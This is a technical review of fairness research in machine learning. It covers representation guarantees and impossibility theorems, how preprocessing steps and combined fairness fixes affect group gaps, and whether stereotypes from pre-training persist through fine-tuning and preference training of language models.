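In the lending example, a shift of 0.05 in each group would raise the limit from 0.15 to 0.25. The guarantee weakens gradually, but a data owner who wants to rely on it needs a rough estimate of how much the applicants will change.

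### Why equalized odds needs the labels

The same proof works for equalized odds when applied separately to each true label. Among those who would repay, 90% of A and 60% of B draw a salary, so the distance is 0.30, and the gap in true positive rates is also 0.30. Among those who would not repay, the distance and the gap in false positive rates are both zero. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) proves related bounds for representations built with the task's labels. These bounds limit the gaps in true and false positive rates for any classifier of restricted complexity later trained on the representation.

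Without labels, a data owner cannot make this check. Suppose half of each group draws a salary, so salary is independent of group. In A, everyone with a salary would repay and no one else would, while in B the reverse is true. A model that approves everyone with a salary satisfies demographic parity, but its true positive rate is 100% for A and 0% for B. In another task on the same population, salary might predict the label equally well in both groups, and the same model would have no gap even though the features are identical.

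Knowing the labels for one task does not guarantee equalized odds for another. Lechner and colleagues consider two different tasks on the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions for both tasks while ensuring that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

The conflict arises because a perfect prediction for one task can also be used as a classifier for the other. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, and a second task is to predict who will keep the same job for a year. In both groups, 80% of those who would repay will keep their job, as will 20% of those who would not. A perfect job prediction used to choose borrowers then satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each group.

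The loan prediction can also serve as a guess about who will keep their job. Among people in A who keep their job, the share who would repay is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. In B it is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. The true positive rates differ by 13 points, even though the first comparison was perfectly fair.

The theorem's statement omits one exception. If the second task is the first with its labels swapped, such as predicting who will default instead of who will repay, a single perfect prediction serves both tasks and satisfies equalized odds for each.

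Predictive parity is even harder to guarantee for every classifier. A classifier can always approve everyone, in which case the share of correct approvals in each group equals that group's base rate. Lechner and colleagues conclude that, even for a single known task, the guarantee is possible only when the groups' base rates are equal.

### Why one cannot judge a feature alone

A data owner might hope to reach a fair representation by examining features one at a time and removing the harmful ones. Lechner and colleagues show why that can fail, using an example with eight people. In each row, one person has a positive label and the other has a negative one:

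| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in A | 1 | 1 |
| Two people in A | 0 | 0 |
| Two people in B | 1 | 0 |
| Two people in B | 0 | 1 |

Each feature is 1 for half the people in each group, whatever their label. A model that uses only one of the features will satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. But the two features together reveal everyone's group, because they match for everyone in A and differ for everyone in B. A lender who approves only people whose features match will approve all of A and nobody in B.

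Feldman and colleagues' repair has the same problem because it handles each feature separately. It would leave these two features unchanged, since each already has the same distribution in both groups. Del Barrio and colleagues extend the repair to several features at once. Farokhi's method also works on combinations of features, and minimizes the change to the data needed to bring the total variation distance below a chosen limit. But the calculation grows quickly, with 20,000 unknowns for just 100 possible combinations of feature values.

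The first feature could also help if it were paired with a different second feature. Suppose the second feature matched the first for everyone who would repay and differed from it for everyone who would not. Neither feature would be any use alone, but together they would predict repayment perfectly in both groups. So whether the first feature is fair depends on which other features are used with it. The same difficulty affects rules about single features, such as "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from using criminal records in hiring.

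The effect of a feature also depends on the user's goal. An extra feature can never make it harder for someone to discriminate on purpose, or to find a model that is both fair and accurate. For someone who cares only about accuracy, it can increase or reduce unfairness. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the lender has only the two features in the table, which reveal an applicant's group but provide no other information about repayment. The most accurate rule is then to approve everyone in A and refuse everyone in B.

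### What remains possible for unknown tasks

Shen and colleagues show that a data owner can still offer approximate guarantees for tasks not yet specified, provided the population stays the same. The guarantees cover seven fairness measures, including demographic parity and both parts of equalized odds. They depend on α, the total variation distance between the groups' feature distributions, and β, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the feature distributions of people with positive labels and people with negative labels. β is 0 when the features are enough to predict the label perfectly.

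If both numbers are 0, equalized odds follows. The features determine the label, so if the features are independent of group, the features and label together are too. The features are therefore also independent of group among people with the same label, and the earlier proof applies. Both numbers can be 0 only when base rates are equal.

When α and β are small but not zero, the worst possible gap is also small. A model that approves both groups at the same rate can favour A among people who would repay only by favouring B among people who would not. To do that, it must mistake some people of one kind for the other, and it can do this for only a few people when the features predict repayment well. In the example where salary meant opposite things in A and B, salary could not predict repayment across the whole population at all, so β is 1 and there is no guarantee.

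Shen and colleagues calculate the worst case exactly by linear programming, a method for finding the largest possible value under linear constraints. They tested this on the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute, and on MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects held by a robot arm, with the object's colour as the group. They created the representations without using the labels of the later tasks.

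| Task | Balanced accuracy | Measured gap in true positive rates | Largest gap the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income | 68.1% | 0.038 | 1 |
| MPI3D: shape | 84.6% | 0.007 | 0.336 |
| MPI3D: size | 86.8% | 0.012 | 0.292 |
| MPI3D: background colour | 96.1% | 0.004 | 0.106 |

For the three MPI3D tasks, the last column equals 2α + β. The guarantee improves as accuracy rises, but even at 96% accuracy it allows a gap more than 20 times the measured one. For income, it allows any gap. The representation still reduced the measured gap for income, which was 0.096 without the fairness step, but balanced accuracy fell from 81.1% to 68.1%.

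These results are compatible with the impossibility theorems because the assumptions differ. Lechner and colleagues either let the population change without limit or require perfect accuracy and exact equalized odds on two tasks at once. Shen and colleagues keep the population fixed, accept approximate fairness, and offer only a weak guarantee for tasks that the features predict poorly. They consider this a minor limitation because, they argue, people are unlikely to use inaccurate models. This argument is weaker in areas such as criminal justice, where courts already use risk scores that are often wrong.

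Both of their numbers must also be estimated from data, and an estimate can be too optimistic. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for demographic parity. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The method then builds a representation, trains an adversary to predict group from it, and tests the adversary on records held back from training. It releases the representation only if a statistical upper limit on the gap is low enough. Otherwise it returns no solution. It does not try again on the same records, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

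Luo and colleagues tested their method on three datasets, allowing a 10% chance of failure, and it kept the gap within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs. This is only a rough check, since each setting had 20 runs. Several earlier methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. The new guarantee covers any later task, including one whose labels change over time, because demographic parity does not involve labels. It assumes that the features keep the same distribution and that the adversary is the best possible, which the face experiment shows is hard to establish.

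However, a change in the features may make fair representations useful for accuracy. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) argues that they don't help when the goal is accurate prediction and the population stays the same, since removing information cannot improve the best possible predictions. If the population changes, removing information about group membership might help a model avoid patterns that no longer hold. The paper hypothesizes that whether this helps depends on what caused the bias in the training data and on how much the original features revealed about group membership.

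## Do fairness fixes at different stages add up?

A developer might combine several fixes, for example by balancing the data, penalizing unfair predictions during training and then adjusting the approval cut-offs. The combined effect is hard to predict from their separate effects. In older tests, two fixes did slightly better than one on average. In a 2026 test on stroke prediction, about three quarters of the combinations failed to narrow the gap between groups. The effects of fixes also combine with those of ordinary preparation steps, such as filling in missing values, which can unintentionally change a model's fairness.

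### Ordinary preparation steps

In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured the effects of 69 preparation steps in 37 real pipelines. Most of the pipelines came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code. The pipelines used the German credit, Adult, COMPAS, bank marketing and Titanic passenger datasets.

To measure a step's effect, the researchers made a copy of the pipeline without that step. They trained both versions on the same 70% of the data and compared their predictions for the other 30%, repeating this ten times. A pipeline can't run without the step that turns categories into numbers, so they instead compared each such step with one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own yes-or-no column.

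To measure a step's effect on demographic parity, they counted the people in each group whom the step moved to a favourable prediction, subtracted those it moved to an unfavourable one, and divided by the group's size. The effect is the difference between the groups' results. Suppose a lender approves 48% of group A and 40% of group B without a step, and 50% of A and 35% of B with it. The step raises A's rate by 2 points and lowers B's by 5, so its effect is −7 points, and the gap widens from 8 points to 15.

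Steps that removed or reshaped data had the largest effects. In the Titanic dataset, where about 20% of records have a missing value, deleting those records made predictions less fair than filling the gaps with an average or the most common value. Several popular fairness toolkits delete incomplete records by default. Keeping only the most predictive features often increased unfairness, while the milder method of removing only features that failed a statistical test had little effect. Rescaling features to a common range was mostly harmless.

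Resampling to even out the labels had the worst effect, increasing bias in three of four datasets. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* also warns that undersampling by label can harm fairness. Unlike joint balancing, this kind of resampling ignores group membership.

In Biswas and Rajan's Titanic example, extracting titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names created a large gap between men and women, but part of that gap reflects accurate prediction, because women really did survive much more often. Biswas and Rajan also found almost no unfairness from the filters ProPublica applied to the COMPAS data, but in this case they measured fairness by race. Earlier work had shown that the filters removed more men than women, so the result doesn't settle whether the filters affected fairness by sex.

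### How the effects of single steps combine

Biswas and Rajan conclude that the fairness of single steps carries through to the whole pipeline. For demographic parity, this follows from arithmetic, because their measure of a step's fairness equals the change the step makes to the pipeline's gap. A step's effect in a different pipeline is harder to predict. In their results, the same rescaling step favoured opposite groups in two German credit pipelines that used different models.

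They also tried using one step to cancel the bias from another. On the German data, undersampling made a nearest-neighbour model favour the privileged group. They then tried seven ways to rescale the features. The one that shifted approvals most towards the other group, by 9.5 points, also reduced the gap between the groups most.

Chance may explain much of this result. The researchers repeated the test with XGBoost, a model made of decision trees. These trees depend on the order of a feature's values, which simple rescaling preserves, so rescaling should hardly affect them. Yet the measured effects of four simple rescaling methods ranged from −3.6 to +5.1 points. With only 1,000 records, shifts of several points can evidently arise by chance.

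There is less evidence on automated cleaning. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) added duplicates and maliciously altered records to two datasets, then tested three remedies: removing the duplicates, removing the altered records, and reducing bias. The first two improved accuracy when used alone, and the third improved fairness. Using all three gave better results overall, but did not match the best single remedy on every measure.

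Order also mattered on one dataset, where reducing bias before cleaning gave a less fair model than cleaning first. To see how this can happen, suppose groups A and B each have 200 positive and 200 negative records, so joint balancing gives every record the same weight. If 100 of B's positive records are duplicates, removing them afterwards leaves B with 100 positives and 200 negatives. Group and label are now linked, and the equal weights don't correct for it.

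*Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that discarding or altering incomplete records can affect fairness. *FairPrep* (2019) presents a framework for testing fairness fixes together with cleaning and scaling choices. The survey *Data Quality Awareness* (2024) still listed the effect of cleaning methods on fairness as a question for research.

### Early tests of combined fixes

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine fixes from the AI Fairness 360 toolkit: two for the data, four for training and three for the model's outputs. It tested each fix alone and all 50 combinations of two or three fixes from different stages. The tests used logistic regression on the Adult, German credit, COMPAS and bank marketing datasets, and measured accuracy, F1 and nine fairness metrics.

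More fixes helped on average, but the benefit soon levelled off. Two fixes beat one in just over half of the comparisons of average fairness scores, and three beat two in exactly half. Three fixes also gave worse accuracy or F1 than two in six of eight comparisons. Ghai and colleagues suggest using two fixes in most cases. However, their comparisons count only how often adding a fix improved the scores, not by how much, so they could miss a few large improvements.

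The choice of fixes mattered more than the number. One pipeline altered the data, trained the model against an automated auditor, and then used reject option classification, which changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. This pipeline appeared more often than any other among the ten best for each measure. When Ghai and colleagues replaced the last step with a method designed to equalize error rates, the new pipeline appeared most often among the ten worst.

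A pipeline could narrow the gap between groups without making the disadvantaged group better off. On the Adult data, 13 pipelines narrowed the gap in false negative rates between men and women, but in ten of them the rate rose for at least one group. In five of those ten, it fell for women and rose for men, so more high-earning men were wrongly classed as low earners. Only three of the 13 reduced the rate for both groups.

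Across all four datasets, as the number of fixes rose from none to three, the average F1 score fell from 69% to 61% for privileged groups and from 63% to 49% for disadvantaged ones. The gap in F1 doubled from 6 points to about 12, even though several other gaps narrowed. However, the rate of favourable predictions for disadvantaged groups rose from 34% to 44%. Someone who distrusts the recorded labels may see this increase as progress despite the lower F1 scores, since F1 measures agreement with those labels.

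### Combined fixes and intersecting groups

Most of these tests compare groups on one attribute at a time, so they can completely miss a gap between smaller groups. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants who are white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It approves 60% of white men and Black women, but 40% of white women and Black men. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants all have a 50% approval rate, even though the rates for the smaller groups differ by 20 points.

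In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested single and combined fixes on groups defined by both race and sex. Their toolkit includes seven types of model, along with fixes for all three stages. They first used synthetic medical datasets, each containing a particular kind of bias that one of the fixes should correct. They then predicted which patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, would have a stroke within two years. They developed the stroke models on data from 8,777 patients and tested them on 2,383 others, who came from different states and later years and included a larger share of Black patients.

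| Average results compared with no fix | One fix | Several fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: change in equalized-odds gap | −0.018 | −0.033 |
| Synthetic data: change in accuracy | −0.4 points | −2.1 points |
| Stroke data: share of runs that narrowed the equalized-odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Stroke data: change in equalized-odds gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Stroke data: change in demographic parity gap | +0.061 | +0.159 |
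| Stroke data: change in accuracy | −1.5 points | −2.6 points |

Combining fixes nearly doubled the improvement in fairness on the synthetic data but more than doubled the average harm on the real data. Souligne and colleagues emphasize that the best combinations beat the best single fixes, which may be useful to a developer who can test many combinations. But a developer who picked a combination without testing it would probably have made the stroke model less fair.

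For the random forest models, the benefits of combining fixes were uneven. Without a fix, the demographic parity gap was 0.032 and the equalized-odds gap was 0.063. Training several models on samples balanced by group cut the demographic parity gap to 0.012. Also reweighting the data beforehand left that gap unchanged, although the equalized-odds gap with both fixes was low, at 0.014. Adding a third fix, which shifted the cut-offs, reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.006 but raised the equalized-odds gap to 0.018.

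These last differences are tiny. The test data included 679 Black patients, so if half were women, a change of 0.6 points in Black women's rate would come from about two people. The combinations that Souligne and colleagues highlight are also the best of many, so luck probably contributed to their scores.

Decision trees improved the most. They started with an equalized-odds gap of 1.0, the largest possible, and three fixes together reduced it to 0.308 while also making the predictions more accurate. One of those fixes replaced a single tree with several, which often improves accuracy whether or not the samples are balanced by group, so part of the gain may come from using a better model.

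### When a last-stage fix makes things worse

The effect of a fix applied to a finished model still depends on earlier stages of the pipeline. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool that chooses separate cut-offs for each group, on eight tasks in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The tasks came from seven independent data sources, and each was tested with two or three models.

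When the tool targeted demographic parity, it narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05. Two kinds of measurement problem explain all five cases where a large gap did not narrow. The table gives some examples, including a random forest on the MEPS medical data that started with a gap between 0.05 and 0.2.

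| Data and model | Gap before and after, as first measured | Gap before and after, with a better measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 0.351 → 0.030 | |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.009 → 0.031 | |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 |
| MEPS, random forest | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.086 → 0.037 |

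In COMPAS, the problem was very small groups. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. The test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so one or two people could determine the gap. Among groups of at least 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap.

The random forests failed because of a conflict between stages. Narla had chosen the cut-offs using the same records that trained the models. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them don't reliably predict its scores on new people. Choosing the cut-offs on separate records solved the problem but made the improvements smaller for the other types of model, so the best way to apply the last fix depended on the type of model.

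Narla suggests measuring the gap before applying the fix. That is sensible, but the evidence about small gaps comes from only two loan datasets. The gradient boosting models in both rarely predicted default at first, which left little room for a gap. In the farm loan data, the tool raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% defaulted. The gap grew as predictions of default became more common.

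In the other loan dataset, the original model predicted default for borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. The tool brought this ratio close to 1 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, twice the true rate. Part of this change came from the tool's accuracy target, which gives equal weight to borrowers who default and those who repay. The study did not test that target without a fairness constraint, so it can't show how much of the change came from each.

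### Fixes on privacy-protected data

Developers also change data for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as protecting privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what is released. Changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. An organization can meet this limit by adding random noise when it generates synthetic records that resemble the originals, but the noise may distort the data more for small groups.

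*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) examined whether eight fairness fixes still work on such data. The study used four datasets, three types of model and 12 privacy levels, and repeated each experiment 20 times. It applied one fix at a time, so it tests how each fix interacts with the privacy step but not how the fixes interact with each other.

Adding a fix reduced the gap in true positive rates by 0.119 on average, and the demographic parity gap by 0.088, compared with using the private data alone. Each gap narrowed in roughly three quarters of the comparisons. But the gap in overall accuracy grew by 0.020 on average and narrowed in only 40% of comparisons, so a fix can bring the groups' approval rates closer together while making their error rates less equal.

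Changing the model's outputs generally gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than changing the data or the training procedure. Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing were the most reliable. Reweighting also narrowed gaps but somewhat reduced accuracy. One method that learns a fair representation nearly eliminated some gaps but greatly reduced accuracy, and on COMPAS it sometimes left only one class of label, so no model could be trained.

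The successful output fixes were tuned on real records that had not gone through the privacy step, so the privacy guarantee did not cover the people in those records. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the experiment with privacy-protected tuning data, the same two methods still gave the best results. A developer can therefore keep the guarantee, but only by checking that the later step preserves it.

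### Why one fix can undo another

Fixes conflict most directly when they aim for different definitions of fairness. Suppose a fix to the data makes approval rates equal, and a final step then enforces equalized odds. If the groups' base rates differ, the final step brings back the gap in approvals even when it works as intended. In the earlier example, with base rates of 60% and 40%, the gap was 16 points.

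Fixes with the same aim do not always add up. If the last step makes approval rates equal across groups, earlier fixes cannot narrow the gap further, though they may change the accuracy of the final decisions. Earlier fixes can also remove information that a later step needs, as in the Amazon review task, where balancing the data made a training penalty less useful.

One argument against combining fixes is that a single fix at the end may be enough. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites a result by Cruz and Hardt that changing the data or the training never gives a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than applying separate cut-offs for each group to the best available models. But separate cut-offs require knowing each person's group when making the decision, which is often impractical and sometimes illegal. A lender who can't use that information has more reason to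 try earlier fixes.

### The kind of bias also matters

A fix can fail because it corrects a problem the data do not have. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) started with student records in which men and women passed at nearly equal rates, and treated these as fair. They added bias to the training data in different ways, applied eight fixes one at a time, and tested the models on the original records.

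For label bias, they lowered the disadvantaged group's scores, so some students who had passed were recorded as failing. For self-selection, they removed members of the disadvantaged group, mostly those with low scores. For malicious selection, they removed successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group.

| Fix | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
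|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Helped | Nearly restored fairness | Nearly restored fairness |
| Deleting the protected attribute | Helped | Nearly restored fairness | Nearly restored fairness |
| Changing training labels ("massaging") | Helped | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Reject option, aiming for demographic parity | Nearly restored fairness | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Equalized odds post-processing | No help or some harm | No help or some harm | No help or some harm |

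Massaging changes the training labels of borderline people until both groups have the same share of positives. This can correct wrong labels, but under selection bias the remaining labels are already right, so massaging introduces new errors. The problem is worse with self-selection. The disadvantaged group's weaker members are missing from the data, so the group already looks unusually successful, and massaging and reject option classification can only move labels or predictions further in its favour.

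These results suggest that a fix added as a precaution could do serious damage, though combining fixes has some appeal because real data may contain several kinds of bias. Legast and colleagues did not test combinations. Their good results for deleting the protected attribute depend on data in which sex had little connection with the outcome, and they expect this fix to work less well when other features reveal a person's group.

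### The labels used for scoring

Even the ranking of fixes depends on which labels the evaluator trusts. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants would repay, but the records mark only 30 of them as creditworthy. One fix leads the lender to approve all 50, and another leads it to approve only the 30. The first is 80% accurate and the second 100% when measured against the records, but the scores are reversed when measured against who would actually repay.

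Defrance and colleagues built ABCFair, a benchmark that can test for this problem. It covers ten fixes and seven definitions of fairness. One of its datasets labels 856 school pupils twice, once with people's guesses about how the pupils would do and once with how they actually did. Models learn from the guesses, and the benchmark scores them against the real results, which are probably less biased. Legast and colleagues report that, in the ABCFair results, some methods that scored well on the biased labels did worse on the fairer ones.

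In Legast and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of fairness fixes depended on whether the test data was fair or biased. When they added label bias to the records of a science course, two versions of reject option classification performed best on the fair test data but looked poor on the biased test data. Massaging, equalized odds post-processing and deleting the protected attribute looked good on the biased data but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair data. A developer with only the biased records would probably have rejected the two best fixes.

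On fair test data, several fixes improved both fairness and accuracy, and demographic parity and equalized odds also improved together. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) similarly argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that different fairness measures should agree on data from a fair world. However, Legast and colleagues chose records in which men and women had nearly equal base rates, so the usual conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds was almost absent from the start. If true base rates differ, the conflict remains even when the labels are perfectly accurate.

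## Does bias carry over through the training phases of language and image models?

Most of the models discussed so far learned from a single dataset, but a modern language model learns from several in sequence. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of examples of what it should do, such as biographies labelled with occupations or questions paired with good answers. Many chatbots then go through preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the better one. Developers of image models often start with a model pre-trained on captioned images, then fine-tune it for a particular task.

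The question "Is the dataset fair?" is therefore ambiguous. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's pre-trained model may control only the last dataset and never see the first. It needs to know whether bias from pre-training will remain after its own training, and whether someone else's fix for that bias will still work.

### Stereotypes appear early

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed bias through every phase by testing more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Most of the evidence on later phases comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models with 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters.

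One of their two main tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference. The other test, StereoSet, works similarly.

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.461 before training and 0.581 after 130,000 steps, about 7% of the way through pre-training. The other 93% added less than two points. Later phases changed the total very little:

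| CrowS-Pairs category | Pairs | Before training | End of pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,677 | 0.461 | 0.597 | 0.591 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| Race | 508 | 0.526 | 0.594 | 0.567 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Gender | 320 | 0.569 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.659 | 0.656 |
| Nationality | 216 | 0.384 | 0.532 | 0.565 | 0.579 | 0.579 |
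| Religion | 111 | 0.207 | 0.432 | 0.414 | 0.432 | 0.441 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 0.431 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.708 | 0.708 |

The final model preferred the stereotype in 1,001 pairs, the same number as at the end of pre-training. As with compressed models, the total does not show changes in individual categories. The score for race fell, while the scores for nationality and physical appearance rose.

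The first column of scores shows a weakness of the test. An untrained model has not learned any stereotypes, yet it prefers the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, presumably because of features such as word length. This means that 0.5 is not a neutral score for every category. The religion score doubled during pre-training, but a reader who saw only the final 0.441 would conclude that the model leans against religious stereotypes.

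### What the pre-training text contributes

If stereotypes come from the text, a model should prefer them most where the text links the words most strongly. Yahia and colleagues measured these links with pointwise mutual information. For a group word u and a descriptive word v, it is

log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ],

where P(u, v) reflects how often the two words appear within 40 words of each other. If "Italy" and "lazy" appeared together twice as often as chance would predict, the value would be 1. If "Italy" and "diligent" appeared together half as often, it would be −1. The difference of 2 would measure how far the text favours the stereotype.

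The researchers compared these differences with the models' preferences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, they found no positive correlation before training, but one appeared by step 2,000 and persisted. The models' language ability improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues suggest that models pick up stereotypes because stereotypes are common patterns in text, and models learn language by learning common patterns.

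As in the earlier study of 400 million captioned images, detailed counts of the data help predict which associations a model will learn. It is harder to predict how changing the data will affect the model. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training text. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to 0.5 on both tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Filtering for quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

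Mixing two collections also gave an unexpected result. Models trained on only one or the other scored 61.0% and 61.9% on StereoSet, while a model trained on a mixture of one quarter and three quarters scored 63.5%. Chance may explain part of this difference, since ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the same test.

### Can later training remove them?

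To find out why the scores barely moved after pre-training, Yahia and colleagues looked inside three small models. They added noise to the words that name a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. Then they restored the model's internal state at one point at a time and measured how much of the preference came back:

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy).

A value of 1 means the whole preference returned. States from the model before post-training (the phases after pre-training) restored about as much of the preference in the post-trained model as that model's own states did. The swap also worked in the other direction. Post-training apparently left the internal basis of the stereotypes intact but changed their strength somewhat. Stereotyped preferences about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

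Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires action during pre-training, but their experiments do not establish this because they did not test debiasing in that phase. They also studied ordinary post-training, which may have included little material aimed at stereotypes.

Work on a different kind of preference shows that later training can change a model's predictions considerably. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless request and a harmful one, stopping just before the result. Pre-trained models mostly treated the coin as fair, while most chat models leaned towards the harmless outcome. In one version of OLMo, this lean appeared during preference training on chat answers, but it did not appear in a sister model whose preference data ranked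 the quality of reasoning. The content of the preference data may therefore matter more than the training phase, although Nguyen did not study demographic groups.

CrowS-Pairs also measures which sentence a model rates as more probable, and a chatbot's answers may not match that rating. A chatbot could learn to say "I can't tell" when asked whether a janitor or a scientist failed classes at school, while still assigning a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a test made up of such questions, but the smaller models strongly favoured particular answer letters, whatever the question. Because the test spreads stereotyped answers evenly across the letters, this pushed the bias scores towards zero.

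### Do early fixes last?

The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that bias passes from a pre-trained model to its later uses. If it is right, one organization could fix the bias in a pre-trained model, and everyone who fine-tuned that model would benefit.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found some support for this hope. Hate speech detectors often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim". The researchers took RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, and fine-tuned it to detect hate speech while minimizing

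prediction loss + α Σ φ(w)².

Here φ(w) is the change in the prediction when the group word w is removed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then discarded the model's final layer and fine-tuned the rest on new data without any fairness fix.

The table shows how unevenly the resulting models flagged harmless sentences about different groups. Each number is the sum of the differences between the false positive rate for each group word and the overall rate, so lower is better. The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

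| Training before the final task | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier fine-tuning | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Earlier fine-tuning, no fix | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Earlier fine-tuning with the fix | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| No earlier fine-tuning, fix in the final task | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The early fix helped most when both rounds of fine-tuning used posts from the same source. When the source changed, most of the improvement came from the extra training, which helped even without a fix. Fixing the final task directly worked best in all three cases.

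There were exceptions in both directions. For tweets in African American English, an early fix worked better than a direct one. Training a model to predict occupations before training it to work out whom a pronoun refers to raised the gender gap on the second task from 8.0 points to 10.5, and the early fix lowered it only to 9.3. One attempt to fix two kinds of bias at once also failed to reduce bias against the groups named in Gab posts.

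Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, were more sceptical. They also used RoBERTa, but changed the pre-trained model before fine-tuning. In some versions they added random noise to its word representations, and in others they removed the directions associated with gender or other group traits. They also tried a model with no pre-training. They then trained each version to predict occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, or to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages.

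These changes greatly altered the bias measured inside the model but had little effect on the final classifiers. Even after the strongest debiasing, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly reduced the typical bias, but the largest biases, such as the bias against the word "gay", did not shrink.

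The fine-tuning data explained much more than the pre-trained model's bias did. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's, while a large reduction in the pre-trained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. These figures come from a regression, so they don't prove that changing the share would change the classifier. When Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the disparities stayed almost the same.

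Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated these experiments with BERT, an older model, and got similar results. They then found a change to the fine-tuning data that did work. When they deleted from the biographies the 75 words that BERT represents as most similar to "he" or "she", the gender gap shrank for every occupation. Balancing the numbers had left other clues to gender in place, as it had with the children in the cooking photographs.

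Pre-training still mattered in the toxicity task. Baksi and colleagues' model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Deleting such words from the fine-tuning data reduced bias only if the model had no pre-training. Baksi and colleagues suggest that BERT had already learned from the web that people use the word as an insult. A developer who inspected only the fine-tuning data could miss this association.

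The two papers on early fixes disagree less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues fixed a model while training it on a task similar to the later one, whereas Steed and colleagues altered general representations of words. Steed and colleagues see their results as broadly consistent with those of Jin and colleagues, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned before. An early fix seems most likely to last when the later task and data resemble those used for the fix. Even then, the developer of the final model has to test that model again.

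### Why internal scores can mislead

Much of this dispute depends on comparing two kinds of measurement. Internal measures assess the associations in a model, such as whether it assigns a higher probability to "she is a nurse" than to "he is a nurse". Task measures assess errors in use, such as how often a classifier fails to recognize a male nurse. Steed and colleagues cite 2021 work by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others that found no reliable correlation between the two for older systems that represent each word by one fixed list of numbers.

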